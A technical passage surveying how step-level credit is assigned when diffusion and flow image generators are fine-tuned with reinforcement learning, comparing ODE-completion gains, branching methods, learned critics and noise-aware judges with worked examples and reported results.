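The one-jump prediction is $qz$, the ODE completion is $z$, and the random completions average $q^{a^2/2}z$, where $a$ sets the noise level in Flow-GRPO's sampler. The table uses the standard value, $a=0.7$.

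| Noise remaining, $s$ | One jump | Average of random completions | ODE completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11$z$ | 0.58$z$ | $z$ |
| 0.5 | 0.71$z$ | 0.92$z$ | $z$ |
| 0.1 | 0.99$z$ | 1.00$z$ | $z$ |

The ODE completion overstates how much the current state determines the outcome, because later noise partly erases that state. The one-jump prediction understates this influence, by a wide margin in the early steps. The figures are only a rough guide, since real images do not follow a bell curve, but they suggest that ODE completions are least reliable in the first few steps. Those steps also have the largest gains, and Savani and colleagues' joint normalisation gives them the most weight.

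If the reward increases linearly with $x$, the overstatement only gives early steps too much weight. With other rewards, it can make the worse state score higher. Suppose the reward is $-(x-1)^2$, which is highest at $x=1$, and two states at $s=0.9$ have $z=1$ and $z=1.5$. Their ODE completions score 0 and −0.25, so the gain favours the first. But later noise pulls both towards zero, and the second has the better expected score, −0.68 compared with −0.83, because it starts further out.

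Scoring an ODE completion gives the exact value of a state for a generator that adds no more noise. The training images were generated with added noise, but people normally use the finished model without it. Part of what counts as an error during training may therefore bring the signal closer to actual use. The match is incomplete because noisy steps still produced the state where the completion starts.

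### The reward gap between training and use

In *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied what they call the reward gap, the difference between the average scores of SDE and ODE images from the same fine-tuned model. In the gain methods with full ODE completions, a trajectory's gains add up to the score of its SDE image minus the score of the ODE image from the same starting noise, so the average total gain equals the reward gap, apart from its sign.

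The two samplers have the same distributions before fine-tuning because the network's output matches the density of noisy states at every noise level. Fine-tuning rewards only the finished images and does nothing to preserve this match, so the distributions may differ afterward. For the same reason, Tweedie's formula is only approximate in a fine-tuned model.

Sheng and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks towards zero in some Gaussian examples as the denoising process gets longer. For more general models with a smooth reward, they bound the gap by a constant times the larger of $\eta$ and $\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the amount of sampling noise relative to a standard diffusion sampler. The constant depends on how sharply the network's output and the reward change with the image, and it may be very large, so the bound is little help in estimating the gap in practice.

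Experiments by Sheng and colleagues suggest that the gap between the scores of SDE and ODE images is often small. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with DDPO and $\eta=1.2$. Over 1,400 training steps, the PickScore rose from 20.82 to 22.42 for SDE images and from 20.73 to 22.32 for ODE images. The gap was about 0.1 at both ends, while both scores improved by about 1.6. On ImageReward, which was not used in training, the gap fell from 0.16 to 0.02. Training collapsed soon afterwards, and the PickScore dropped to 18.92 for SDE images and 17.04 for ODE images. Which images score higher also depends on the method. With MixGRPO, which adds noise only within a moving window of steps, ODE images from FLUX scored higher than those from the sampler used in training.

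A small reward gap is reassuring about how the model will perform in use, but it is weak evidence that the gains are accurate. The gap is a difference between averages over all starting noises, so estimates that are too high for some states can cancel out estimates that are too low for others. Training on gains requires an accurate estimate for each state being compared.

### Noise that later steps cannot remove

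If the SDE and ODE distributions were exactly equal, the average gain at every step would be zero. But Deng and colleagues found that at Flow-GRPO's usual noise level, $a = 0.7$, every trajectory they plotted had a negative gain at the second-to-last step. Lowering $a$ to 0.5 made the gains at that step more balanced, and raising it to 0.8 made the imbalance worse.

The likely cause is that ten steps are too few, because the noise that Flow-GRPO's sampler adds and the noise it removes balance only for infinitely small steps. After a step from $s$ to $s-\delta$, the noise should have a variance of $(s-\delta)^2$. Even if the network predicts perfectly, the update formula gives

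$$(s-\delta)^2+\delta^2\left(\frac{\sigma_s^2}{s}+\frac{\sigma_s^4}{4s^2}\right)$$

With ten equal steps and $a=0.7$, the excess is 8% for the step from $s=0.5$ to 0.4 but 71% for the second-to-last step, from 0.2 to 0.1. The image then contains more noise than the network was trained to remove at that point, and the one remaining step cannot remove the rest. A completion that starts before the noisy step avoids this extra noise, which would explain why its image scores higher.

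DenseGRPO sets a separate noise level for each step before training begins. It samples a batch of trajectories and counts the positive and negative gains at each step. If the two counts differ by less than 2, it raises the noise level at that step by 0.01. Otherwise it lowers the level by the same amount. After many rounds, each step has roughly the most noise that still keeps the two counts nearly equal, and these levels stay fixed during training.

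Deng and colleagues argue that a step with only negative gains offers no positive guidance. But DenseGRPO subtracts the group's average gain at each step, so this cannot be the whole explanation. If a step lowers the rewards of two images by 0.1 and 0.3, the first still gets a positive advantage. Noise that spoils every image probably does harm in other ways, such as leading the generator into states that were absent from its original training.

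Calibrating the noise levels improved PickScore over a uniform level, but DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO even with uniform noise, so some of its advantage comes from rewarding each step's gain. Deng and colleagues did not train Flow-GRPO with calibrated noise, so their results don't show whether calibration also helps when every step gets the same credit.

A test of a different remedy suggests that cleaner sampling helps both kinds of credit. Savani and colleagues rebuild the next state from the predicted image $\hat x_0$, the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ and fresh noise $\xi$:

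$$x_{s-\delta}=(1-s+\delta)\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{(s-\delta)^2-\sigma^2}\;\hat\varepsilon+\sigma\,\xi$$

The two noise terms have a combined variance of exactly $(s-\delta)^2$, so no excess noise builds up. This sampler substantially improved both Flow-GRPO and Stepwise-Flow-GRPO, and the gain-based method still performed better. The noise level is $\sigma=0.9\,(s-\delta)\sqrt{1-s}$, which is zero at the first step and, with ten equal steps, peaks at $s=0.7$. Savani and colleagues' main text, however, describes the noise as strongest at the start.

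### How good does the prediction have to be?

Deng and colleagues trained three versions of DenseGRPO, which used one ODE step, two steps, or all the remaining steps to predict each image. More steps gave a higher PickScore, and the one-step version did worse than Flow-GRPO. Step-level credit based on blurry predictions can therefore give worse results than no step-level credit. Deng and colleagues attribute this to reward models being built for clean images.

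Savani and colleagues' evidence is less clear because their main text and appendix conflict on whether two steps are enough. In the main text, they write that one to three steps give noisy estimates that weaken training, while six to ten bring almost no further improvement over five. In the appendix, they find similar learning curves for two, five and eight steps, but they do not test one step.

The results are consistent if predicting the image in one jump is too crude and predicting it in two steps is enough for some methods but not others. The poor result for predicted images in CoCA's ablation is weak evidence on this question, because the way CoCA calculates shares could have caused it.

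Deng and colleagues also compared the PickScores predicted from their full completions with the final score. In the trajectories they plotted, the predictions stayed close to the final score, and the images ranked in the same order at every step. Tong and colleagues, who use the same kind of completion, show trajectories whose scores often go up and down, and Savani and colleagues show curves that cross. Each plot covers only a few images.

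Estimates can predict the final score well and still predict the gain poorly. Suppose two images would finish at 22 and 20, and each estimate is wrong by up to 0.1. The estimates always rank the images correctly, but the error in a gain can reach 0.2, so a true gain of 0.05 can easily come out negative. Images in a group that share the same starting noise are also likely to be more alike, which makes their order harder to predict.

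In another ablation, Deng and colleagues trained each step on the score predicted after it, $\Phi(x_{t-1})$, without subtracting the score predicted before it, $\Phi(x_t)$. This version also beat Flow-GRPO. Savani and colleagues warn that rewarding predicted scores directly would favour good intermediate predictions over a good final image. Their warning applies when a method adds up these scores over the trajectory. When each step counts only its own score, subtracting $\Phi(x_t)$ only changes the baseline, so training on scores or on gains gives the same expected gradient before normalisation. Both versions ignore the noise of all later steps, and the result suggests that ignoring this noise accounts for a large part of the benefit.

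### Steps that pay off later

When the potential is imperfect, training on each step's gain can penalise a step that lowers the estimate now but leads to a better image.

Savani and colleagues defend the one-step signal with a theory of diminishing returns. A reward is submodular if the same addition is worth less the more one already has, and monotone if no addition lowers it. For a reward with both properties, repeatedly choosing the item with the largest immediate gain reaches at least 63% of the best possible total. They cite an extension of this result to policy-gradient training with a KL penalty. They do not verify that image rewards are submodular, but they point out that gains shrink during denoising and that the method works well.

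This is weak support for assuming that the reward is monotone and submodular. The paper's example trajectories have scores that fall and recover, so the estimated reward is not monotone, and the method depends on penalising those falls. Shrinking gains also don't establish submodularity, which compares the same change made earlier and later. Late steps may gain less because they can alter only fine detail. The assumption also rules out the case that matters most here, a step whose benefit appears only in combination with a later one.

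They also tested a form of generalized advantage estimation, with a factor of $\gamma=0.95$, that should have credited each step with later gains. The printed formula for the signal at step $t$ is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-t}\gamma^k g_{t+k}$$

where $g_t$ is the gain of the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$. Because $t$ counts down to the finished image, $g_{t+1}$ and $g_{t+2}$ belong to earlier steps. Later gains would be $g_{t-1}$ and $g_{t-2}$.

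The variant brought no significant improvement, but the interpretation depends on whether the code follows the printed formula. If it does, the extra gains are already fixed before the step, so they add noise to the gradient without changing its expected value, and the experiment did not test short-sightedness. If the code uses later gains instead, the result suggests that short-sightedness did little harm when training on PickScore. With ten steps, the last gain would then have counted for 63% of its full value at the first step.

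TP-GRPO gives some steps credit for the whole remaining improvement, $r-\Phi(x_t)$, in place of their own gain. Tong and colleagues call these steps turning points and identify them from the signs of the changes. A trajectory's overall trend is upward if its final score is above the first estimate, and downward if it is below. A step is a turning point when it meets three conditions:

- the previous step moved against the overall trend
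- the present step moves with it
- the total change from the present state to the finished image has the same direction as the present gain

Suppose the estimates along a short trajectory are 0.50, 0.45, 0.47, 0.60 and 0.70. The overall trend is upward, but the first step moves down and the second moves up, so the second step is a turning point and its reward rises from 0.02 to 0.25. The method treats bad turning points the same way, so a step that starts a lasting decline gets a larger penalty. The first step has no predecessor, so it counts as a turning point if it moves with the overall trend. A stricter version also requires the score to keep moving in the same direction, on balance, after the step, so the replacement reward is always larger than the original gain. At any step, about 11% to 16% of images are at a turning point, and this share stays stable during training.

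Tong and colleagues prove that TP-GRPO's replacement reward always has the same sign as the step's own gain, so the rule can change the size of a step's reward but cannot make a negative reward positive. A step that lowers the estimate but leads to a better final image fails the third condition and keeps its negative reward, which means the rule cannot correct the most serious kind of short-sighted credit assignment.

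The rule can also reward a step for later noise. Suppose the first step lowers the estimate by 0.2, the second raises it by 0.1, and later noise adds or subtracts 0.5 with equal probability. If the noise adds 0.5, the second step is a turning point and receives 0.6, the whole remaining change. If the noise subtracts 0.5, the overall trend is downward, so the step receives only its own gain of 0.1. The average reward is 0.35, although the step's true contribution is 0.1. Crediting the whole remaining change in every case would avoid this bias, because the noise would average to zero.

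In tests, both versions of TP-GRPO scored higher than Flow-GRPO on the reward used in training.

| Training reward | Flow-GRPO | TP-GRPO, basic rule | TP-GRPO, stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.9673 | 0.9714 | 0.9725 |
| Text accuracy | 0.9579 | 0.9718 | 0.9651 |
| PickScore | 24.02 | 24.73 | 24.67 |

PickScore improves substantially, but the other two rewards were already near their maximum. Neither rule is consistently better. The scores are not comparable with those for DenseGRPO, because Tong and colleagues used a KL penalty a hundred times weaker and their Flow-GRPO baseline was already higher.

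Tong and colleagues also varied the number of steps with added noise. Eight steps worked slightly better than all ten, but four were much worse. They attribute the drop to missed turning points in the later steps, but those steps also received no training, which may be enough to explain it. Noise levels of 0.4 and 1.0 did worse than 0.7, but TP-GRPO outperformed Flow-GRPO at every level they tried.

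None of these experiments isolates the effect of turning points. Tong and colleagues did not train a version that used only ordinary gains at every step, and DenseGRPO beat Flow-GRPO using only such gains. The improvement from Tong and colleagues' method may therefore come mostly or entirely from the gains it shares with DenseGRPO.

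## Comparing images that share part of their history

The gain methods compare predictions from before and after a step on a single trajectory, whereas branching compares several outcomes of the same step. The generator runs to a chosen step, draws several next states from the same noisy state, and finishes an image from each. The reward model scores only the finished images. Because these images have the same history up to the chosen step, any difference in their scores must come from that step or later ones. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) relates branching to vine sampling, which an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, used to reduce variance.

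### Estimating the advantage of one step

Suppose the generator draws $K$ next states from $x_t$ and finishes one image from each, with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$. The signal for branch $j$ is

$$\hat A_j=r_j-\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}r_i$$

If the current policy draws the branches independently and finishes them with its usual noise, $r_j$ averages $V(x_{t-1}^{(j)})$ over the later noise. The other branches' scores average $V(x_t)$. For a given next state, the signal therefore averages

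$$\mathbb E\big[\hat A_j\,\big|\,x_t,x_{t-1}^{(j)}\big]=\frac{K-1}{K}\Big(V(x_{t-1}^{(j)})-V(x_t)\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the true advantage of the step. The factor in front of it is the same for every branch, and GRPO has it too. Comparing each branch with the average of the other branches removes this factor. The estimate is then unbiased, unless the method also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, as GRPO does.

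In the following invented example, $x_t$ has a value of 21.0 and leads to four branches. The generator finishes each branch once with its usual noise and once without any.

| Branch | True advantage | Score, random finish | Signal | Score, noise-free finish | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 21.9 | +0.9 |
| B | +0.2 | 22.0 | +0.9 | 21.3 | +0.3 |
| C | −0.2 | 20.5 | −0.6 | 20.7 | −0.3 |
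| D | −0.6 | 20.8 | −0.3 | 20.1 | −0.9 |

With random finishes, branch B gets the largest signal because of luck in the later steps, and branch A gets none even though it is the best. If the generator finished the same four branches many times, A's signal would average +0.6. The noise-free finishes rank the branches correctly with one image each, but they overstate the differences by half.

### What happens after the branching point

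When the branches are finished with random sampling, sharing the history removes the noise from the starting state and earlier steps but leaves the noise from all later steps. The effect is about the same as subtracting a perfect potential, so it helps the late steps a lot and the first step hardly at all. With four branches, the baseline is only an estimate of $V(x_t)$, which makes the variance a third higher than if $V(x_t)$ were known.

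Finishing several images from each next state and averaging their scores reduces the noise from later steps. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO* (2025) derives a similar result for language models. More continuations of the same beginning reduce the noise in the estimate, but adding only more beginnings can't reduce it below a certain level.

If the generator adds no noise after the branching step, each next state leads to exactly one image. One image per branch is then enough, because all differences within the set come from that step. However, as with DenseGRPO's ODE completions, the image's score can be a poor guide to the scores that random sampling would produce from the same state.

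After the branching step, TempFlow-GRPO completes each image without adding noise. The paper claims that the variance in reward and every improvement that depends on the network's weights then come from the branching step. This is correct for the variance among branches from one state, but not for the improvements, because the same network also computes the noise-free steps and an update changes those too.

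A short derivation shows why the method can still work. For a noise-free image, the chain rule gives the effect of the weights on the score as

$$\frac{dr}{d\theta}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial r}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

where the last factor covers only the direct effect of the weights on step $t$. When the added noise is small, branching at step $t$ estimates that step's term in the sum. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, all the terms have the same extra constant factor. Branching at every step and adding the results, without normalisation, therefore approximates the gradient of the score of noise-free images, and people normally use the finished model without noise. Skipping steps leaves terms out of the sum, and normalising each step separately changes their weights.

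### Crediting a stretch of steps

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Alignment*, keep all the steps random. Their method, B2-DiffuRL, first trains only the last few of 20 steps, then gradually extends this stretch back towards pure noise. They call this backward progressive training, and they expect the late steps to be easier to learn because the images are clearer by then. The generator draws several continuations from one state at the start of the stretch, and all the steps in the stretch receive the same signal from the finished image.

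Every step in the stretch gets the same credit. If the stretch covers five steps, each signal includes the noise from those five steps but not from the 15 before them. By the end of training, the stretch covers the whole trajectory, so the images share only their starting noise, as in DanceGRPO.

B2-DiffuRL trains on only the best and worst images from each set of branches, and only if the best scored above average and the worst below. This selection can bias the update. Suppose a generator chooses equally often between option A, which always scores 21, and option B, which scores 22.5 a fifth of the time and 20 otherwise. B averages only 20.5, but in a large set the best and worst images both come from B. Relative to the overall average of 20.75, their scores are +1.75 and −0.75, so the update makes B more likely even though it is worse on average.

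Hu and colleagues compared B2-DiffuRL with DDPO by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each. The reward was CLIPScore, CLIP's measure of the similarity between image and prompt. On all three types of prompt, B2-DiffuRL scored higher than DDPO almost throughout training for the same number of scored images, up to about 25,000. On new prompts about animals and activities, CLIPScore was 0.352 for the original model, 0.370 after DDPO and 0.375 after B2-DiffuRL. More than 80 people also picked which of three images, one from each model, best fitted the prompt. They chose B2-DiffuRL's image in 69% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of prompt.

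Progressive training without branching also reached a higher reward than DDPO, and adding branching raised the reward further. Branching had a clearer effect on diversity, which Hu and colleagues measured with the inception score. The score fell from 1.318 in the original model to 1.289 with DDPO, 1.293 with progressive training alone, and 1.313 with progressive training and branching together.

Their explanation is that branches from a half-finished image have the same style, so the generator cannot learn to draw everything as a cartoon just because cartoons score well. This is plausible, but more accurate credit would have the opposite effect. If cartoons do score higher, the original objective favours them, so accurate credit for the early steps would teach the generator to draw them.

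### One random step at a time

TempFlow-GRPO (He et al.) branches at every denoising step. To create a branch, the generator follows the ODE to that step, adds noise once, and finishes with the ODE. The method uses four starting noises with six branches each, so every step has a group of 24 images, the same size as in Flow-GRPO. The best version compares only the six branches with the same starting noise, because comparing all 24 would bring differences between the starting noises back into the signal. In tests with 24 images, more starting noises made training faster at first, but more branches gave better results later.

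On GenEval, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.88 for Flow-GRPO after the same number. It reached 0.95 in about 2,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO took about 5,600. Its PickScore was about 1.7% higher than Flow-GRPO's and 1.0% higher than that of an improved Flow-GRPO that normalises scores for each prompt. With FLUX and a newer reward model, HPSv3, it took 80 steps to match Flow-GRPO's result at 300 steps. It also took 150 iterations to match DanceGRPO's result at 300 iterations.

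These results come from using branching and the noise weights together. He et al. attribute a GenEval improvement of about 5% to branching, another 2% to comparing images with the same starting noise, and 10% to the weights. The effect of branching is also hard to separate from that of more data, because each training step scores a separate group of 24 images for every branching point.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, use nearly the same branching in Granular-GRPO, where each group consists of 12 branches from a single starting noise. But they train only the first eight of 16 steps, arguing that the early steps set the overall direction and that training the later ones adds little. Savani and colleagues say an advantage of their gains is that nobody has to select the steps by hand.

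Zhou and colleagues noticed that the number of steps used to finish an image changes its fine detail, which can change how the reward model ranks the branches. They therefore finish each branch three times, using every remaining step, every second one and every third one. They normalise the scores within each set and add them up. This makes the ranking less dependent on one way of finishing, but all three finishes are noise-free, so they do not average over the random outcomes of later steps.

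They trained FLUX on HPSv2.1 alone and on HPSv2.1 together with CLIPScore. The table gives the HPSv2.1 score on test prompts.

| Method | Trained on HPSv2.1 | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.305 | 0.305 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.353 | 0.331 |
| MixGRPO | 0.378 | 0.363 |
| Granular-GRPO, one finish | 0.376 | 0.372 |
| Granular-GRPO, three finishes | 0.385 | 0.376 |

The comparison with MixGRPO is the most informative, because MixGRPO also adds noise to only a few steps at a time but gives them all the same credit. When HPSv2.1 was the only reward, branching with one finish scored slightly lower than MixGRPO. Much of the improvement over DanceGRPO may therefore come from limiting the noise to a few steps, whether or not each step gets its own credit. Branching did better than MixGRPO when training used both rewards. The version with three finishes scored highest in both settings,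 but it also required evaluating three times as many images as the version with one.

### Branches that branch again

*BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates the images for each prompt as a tree. They all start from the same noise, and each branch splits in two at the first, fourth, seventh and tenth of 20 steps, which produces 16 images. The signal for a step comes from the scores of all the images that descend from it. Each branch of the first split therefore gets an average over eight images, while each branch of the last split gets the score of one image. The averaging is strongest in the early steps, where the noise from later steps is greatest.

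Li and colleagues state in an appendix that averaging over $n$ images divides the variance by $n$. This would be true if the images were independent, but images that stay together for several more steps share the noise of those steps, so the variance falls by less. The default method also gives more weight to images with more probable trajectories. Since the policy already draws probable trajectories more often, a plain average is the unbiased choice, and they acknowledge that their weights are not strictly unbiased. The choice made little difference to the final HPSv2.1 score, which was 0.363 with the weights and 0.361 without.

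BranchGRPO compares each state's average with those of all other states at the same step and divides the difference by their standard deviation. There are only two states after the first split, so their signals always have opposite signs and the same fixed size, even if their averages are almost identical. After the tenth step there are no more splits, although the sampler keeps adding noise. The remaining steps of each image, which make up half of its trajectory, therefore all receive the same signal.

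The experiments fine-tuned FLUX on HPSv2.1. DanceGRPO took 698 seconds per iteration and reached a score of 0.360, while BranchGRPO took 493 seconds and reached 0.363. A version of BranchGRPO that skipped the updates in a moving window of four steps took 314 seconds and reached 0.369. The abstract gives an improvement of up to 16% over DanceGRPO, and Liu and colleagues repeat this figure in their survey, but the best score in the results is only 2.5% higher. The 16% may come from comparing the plain version of BranchGRPO with FLUX before fine-tuning, where the difference is 16%.

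The survey also describes TreeGRPO, which is closer to the estimator above because it compares a branch with its siblings from the same state. The survey reports that TreeGRPO trained 2.4 times faster with the same alignment quality.

### What branching costs

Suppose $k$ of $T$ steps remain at the branching point. Reaching that state and computing the network's output there takes $T-k+1$ network evaluations, which all $K$ branches share. Each branch then needs $k-1$ more, so the total is

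$$T-k+1+K(k-1)$$

compared with $KT$ for separate trajectories. With 20 steps and four branches, splitting when five steps remain costs 32 evaluations instead of 80. Splitting at the first step saves almost nothing.

Branching at every step along one noise-free trajectory takes $T+KT(T-1)/2$ evaluations and produces $KT$ scored images. Generating these images separately would take $KT^2$ evaluations, about twice as many. The table applies these counts to one prompt and excludes the updates. The BranchGRPO figure comes from the paper's reported average of 13.68 evaluations per image.

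| Method | Network evaluations | Scored images | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate trajectories, 10 steps | 240 | 24 | 10 |
| TempFlow-GRPO, 10 steps | 1,120 | 240 | 4.7 |
| Separate trajectories, 16 steps | 192 | 12 | 16 |
| Granular-GRPO, one finish | 1,112 | 96 | 11.6 |
| Granular-GRPO, three finishes | about 2,080 | 288 | 7.2 |
| Separate trajectories, 20 steps | 320 | 16 | 20 |
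| BranchGRPO, 20 steps | 219 | 16 | 13.7 |

BranchGRPO is the only one of these methods that reduces the total computation needed for sampling. Moving its splits later, to steps 1, 6, 11 and 16, reduced sampling to 9.4 evaluations per image but lowered the HPSv2.1 score from 0.363 to 0.354.

Sampling in TempFlow-GRPO takes about 4.5 times as much computation as in Flow-GRPO, according to He and colleagues, which is close to the ratio in the table. The updates take the same time. They report that at higher resolutions TempFlow-GRPO still reached Flow-GRPO's final reward in a third to a half of the training time. Granular-GRPO also reduces the computation needed for updates. All 12 branches at a step start from the same state, so the update can use a single network output for all of them.

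Single-step branching gives less noisy signals, but each scored image trains only one step, while under uniform credit it trains all of them. Suppose the $T$ steps contribute equally to the variance of the score. A branching signal then has $1/T$ of the variance, but the same number of scored images provides only $1/T$ as many signals for each step. These effects cancel, so the updates are equally noisy. In this idealised case, TempFlow-GRPO reduces the noise variance tenfold by scoring ten times as many images, and it saves compute because each image takes less compute to generate and is used in fewer updates. Branching would also need fewer scored images if the steps with the largest gradient terms had the least effect on the score, as seems to be true of late steps when the reward is PickScore.

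## Training a judge for unfinished images

Branching scores only finished images, so each signal requires extra denoising. A judge that scored unfinished images directly would avoid this. Ordinary reward models score unfinished images poorly because they are trained on finished ones. A half-denoised state resembles nothing in their training data, and a finished image predicted from it in a single step is usually too blurry to judge fairly.

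Two kinds of network can judge unfinished images. A critic learns from the generator's trajectories to predict the finished image's score. A step-aware preference model learns from human comparisons of pairs of images, after its developers have added noise to both images in each pair.

### Predicting the final score

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, trained a critic as part of temporal diffusion policy optimization (TDPO). They decode each noisy latent into a picture, pass it through the reward model's own image encoder, and feed the result to a small five-layer network. If $\hat V(x_t)$ is the network's output and $r$ is the score of the image that the trajectory produced, training minimises

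$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat V(x_t)-r)^2\big]$$

The conditional average minimizes squared error, so with enough data and capacity, the critic becomes the value function of the policy that made the images. It needs no human labels for noisy states, and because it keeps training alongside the generator, it can follow the policy as it changes.

The signal for the step out of $x_t$ is $r-\hat V(x_t)$. Zhang and colleagues' gradient formula uses it only to multiply the step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, which cannot affect $\hat V(x_t)$. The critic is therefore a baseline, and TDPO keeps the original objective even if the critic is poor. Zhang and colleagues call the signal a temporal reward and describe a new decision problem with a reward at every step. If training did add up these signals as rewards, it would encourage the generator to pass through states with low predicted scores.

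On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TDPO reached higher rewards than DDPO for the same number of scored images, whether the reward was PickScore, HPSv2 or an aesthetic score. TDPO updates the generator 100 times per round, separately for each denoising step, while the standard DDPO code updates it twice per round. More frequent updates also sped up DDPO, but TDPO still beat a version of DDPO with 100 updates, so the critic probably helped. All these runs used the same random seed.

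When the reward was HPSv2, replacing the critic's encoder with the aesthetic predictor's encoder made training much less effective. A poor baseline does not bias the plain gradient, so the likely cause is extra noise in the updates.

Even with a perfect critic, noise from later steps remains in the training signal. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, a later method called VGPO also learns a value function and uses it to estimate a separate advantage for each step.

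### Ranking noisy states

Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, trained a judge on human comparisons instead. Their method, SPO, fine-tunes PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic comparisons. For each pair, they pick a random noise level, add the same noise to both images and keep the human label, assuming that noise does not change which image is better. The judge receives the step number and a one-jump prediction of each clean image, and learns to give the preferred one a higher score.

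To train the generator, SPO draws several candidate next states from one noisy state. The judge picks the best and the worst, which become the preferred and rejected examples in a DPO loss. Generation then continues from a random candidate. Each candidate is an ordinary draw from the policy, so choosing at random keeps training on states the generator would normally reach, whereas always choosing the best would not.

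On SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, SPO raised the HPSv2 score from 26.95 to 31.80 and an aesthetic score from 5.95 to 6.36. Diffusion-DPO, which applies the preference label for two finished images to every step of their trajectories, reached 29.31 and 6.02. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the judge, because SPO trained on newly generated images while Diffusion-DPO trained on a fixed dataset.

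Liang and colleagues acknowledge that SPO does little to improve how well images match their prompts. They also say it cannot train flow-matching models, which lack random steps, but the stochastic samplers of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO have since removed that obstacle.

*Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) attributes the weak effect on prompt agreement to the judge's training data. It argues that artificially noised images may imperfectly represent the generator's actual denoising steps, so the judge favours fine detail over layout. A simpler explanation is that SPO compares candidates with nearly the same layout. It skips the noisiest steps and draws both candidates from the same later state, so even a perfect judge could provide little training signal about layout. Liang and colleagues chose such pairs to make the judge concentrate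 on detail. On SDXL, the candidates differed so little after one step that Liang's team ran each for several steps before comparing them.

*Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced LPO, which turns a diffusion model into the judge. A diffusion model has already learned to process latents at every noise level, so it can score them without a decoded picture or a blurry prediction. The paper also criticizes Diffusion-DPO for copying the final image's label to every step, because the better of two images may not be better at every step. The same criticism applies to SPO, which copies labels to noisy images when training the judge, though not when training the generator.

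### What a copied label teaches

Suppose image A beats image B because B contains a six-fingered hand, although B has the better composition. Under heavy noise only the composition is visible, so the copied label marks the better composition as the loser. This label is misleading, but the judge trains on many pairs, including some in which images with B's composition have normal hands and win, so it learns how often each composition wins.

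More precisely, let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the noisy versions of the two images. The best possible prediction is

$$P(A\ \text{wins}\mid y_A,y_B)=\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}\,\middle|\,y_A,y_B\right]$$

where the average runs over all the finished images in the training data that could lie behind these two noisy states. If the scores of those images do not vary too much, the judge's score for a noisy state is roughly their average score, apart from a constant. Errors in individual labels then act as noise, which more data will average out.

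The value function is also an average score, but over the images that the current generator would make from that state. The two averages can differ because the judge's training images come from elsewhere. In a hypothetical example, portraits with visible hands win 60% of comparisons in the data, but the generator draws hands badly, so its own portraits with hands win only 30%. The judge gives high scores to noisy states that are likely to become such portraits, so training steers the generator towards images it makes poorly. More data of the same kind would not correct this. The generator also changes during fine-tuning while the judge stays fixed, whereas TDPO retrains its critic throughout.

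A second difference remains even if the judge trains on the generator's own images. The finished images that could have been mixed with noise to produce a given state match that state's random completions only if the sampler adds exactly the noise needed to reverse the mixing. For Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, this requires $a=\sqrt2$, about twice the usual 0.7. In the earlier bell-curve example, a state at $s=0.9$ that lies $z$ standard deviations above average has random completions that average $0.58z$ with $a=0.7$, but the finished images that could have produced it average only $0.11z$.

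If the reward rises linearly, the judge only understates the differences, and normalising the scores within a group corrects this. With the reward $-(x-1)^2$, the judge can rank the wrong state higher. States with $z=1.5$ and $z=2.5$ have true expected scores of −0.68 and −0.87, but averaging over the images behind them gives −1.68 and −1.51.

### A diffusion model as judge

Zhang, Yang and colleagues developed the diffusion-based judge further in *DRM*. Their diffusion-based reward model (DRM) takes a noisy latent, its noise level and the prompt as input. It consists of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium network without its last three layers, plus a small output network that turns the internal features into one score. They fine-tune all of the model's roughly 2 billion parameters.

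The training data are 1.4 million human comparisons from three collections. Both finished images in each pair are encoded as latents, noise is added at a random level, and the pair keeps its original label. The loss is ImageReward's, with the judge's score $D$ for each noisy latent replacing the finished image's score.

DRM's accuracy depends heavily on the diffusion model's original training. After one pass through the data at 256 pixels, DRM predicted 71.9% of the human choices in the HPDv3 test set, while the same network with random initial weights predicted 59.3%. Training at 512 pixels raised DRM's accuracy to 74.0%. HPSv3, a reward model for finished images, scored 66.3% with a model of similar size and 76.9% with 7 billion parameters.

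On noisy images, DRM's accuracy was 73.0% at noise level 500 and 65.1% at level 750, where 1,000 is pure noise. It must fall to 50% at pure noise, which contains no trace of either image. These figures are for pairs of separate images. In training, DRM has to rank candidates that come from the same noisy state and look much more alike, so its accuracy there could be considerably lower.

Step-GRPO uses DRM to train the generator. At each denoising step it draws $k$ candidate next states from the current one, scores them with DRM and normalises the scores as GRPO does within a group. This resembles branching, except that DRM scores the candidates immediately, without an image being finished from each. Errors that shift every candidate's score by the same amount cancel out. But when the candidates hardly differ, DRM's errors may largely determine the ranking, and dividing by the standard deviation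 gives that ranking as much weight as any other.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several combinations of reward and method, using $k=6$ for Step-GRPO. They scored the resulting images with three reward models.

| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore, uniform credit | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3, uniform credit | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
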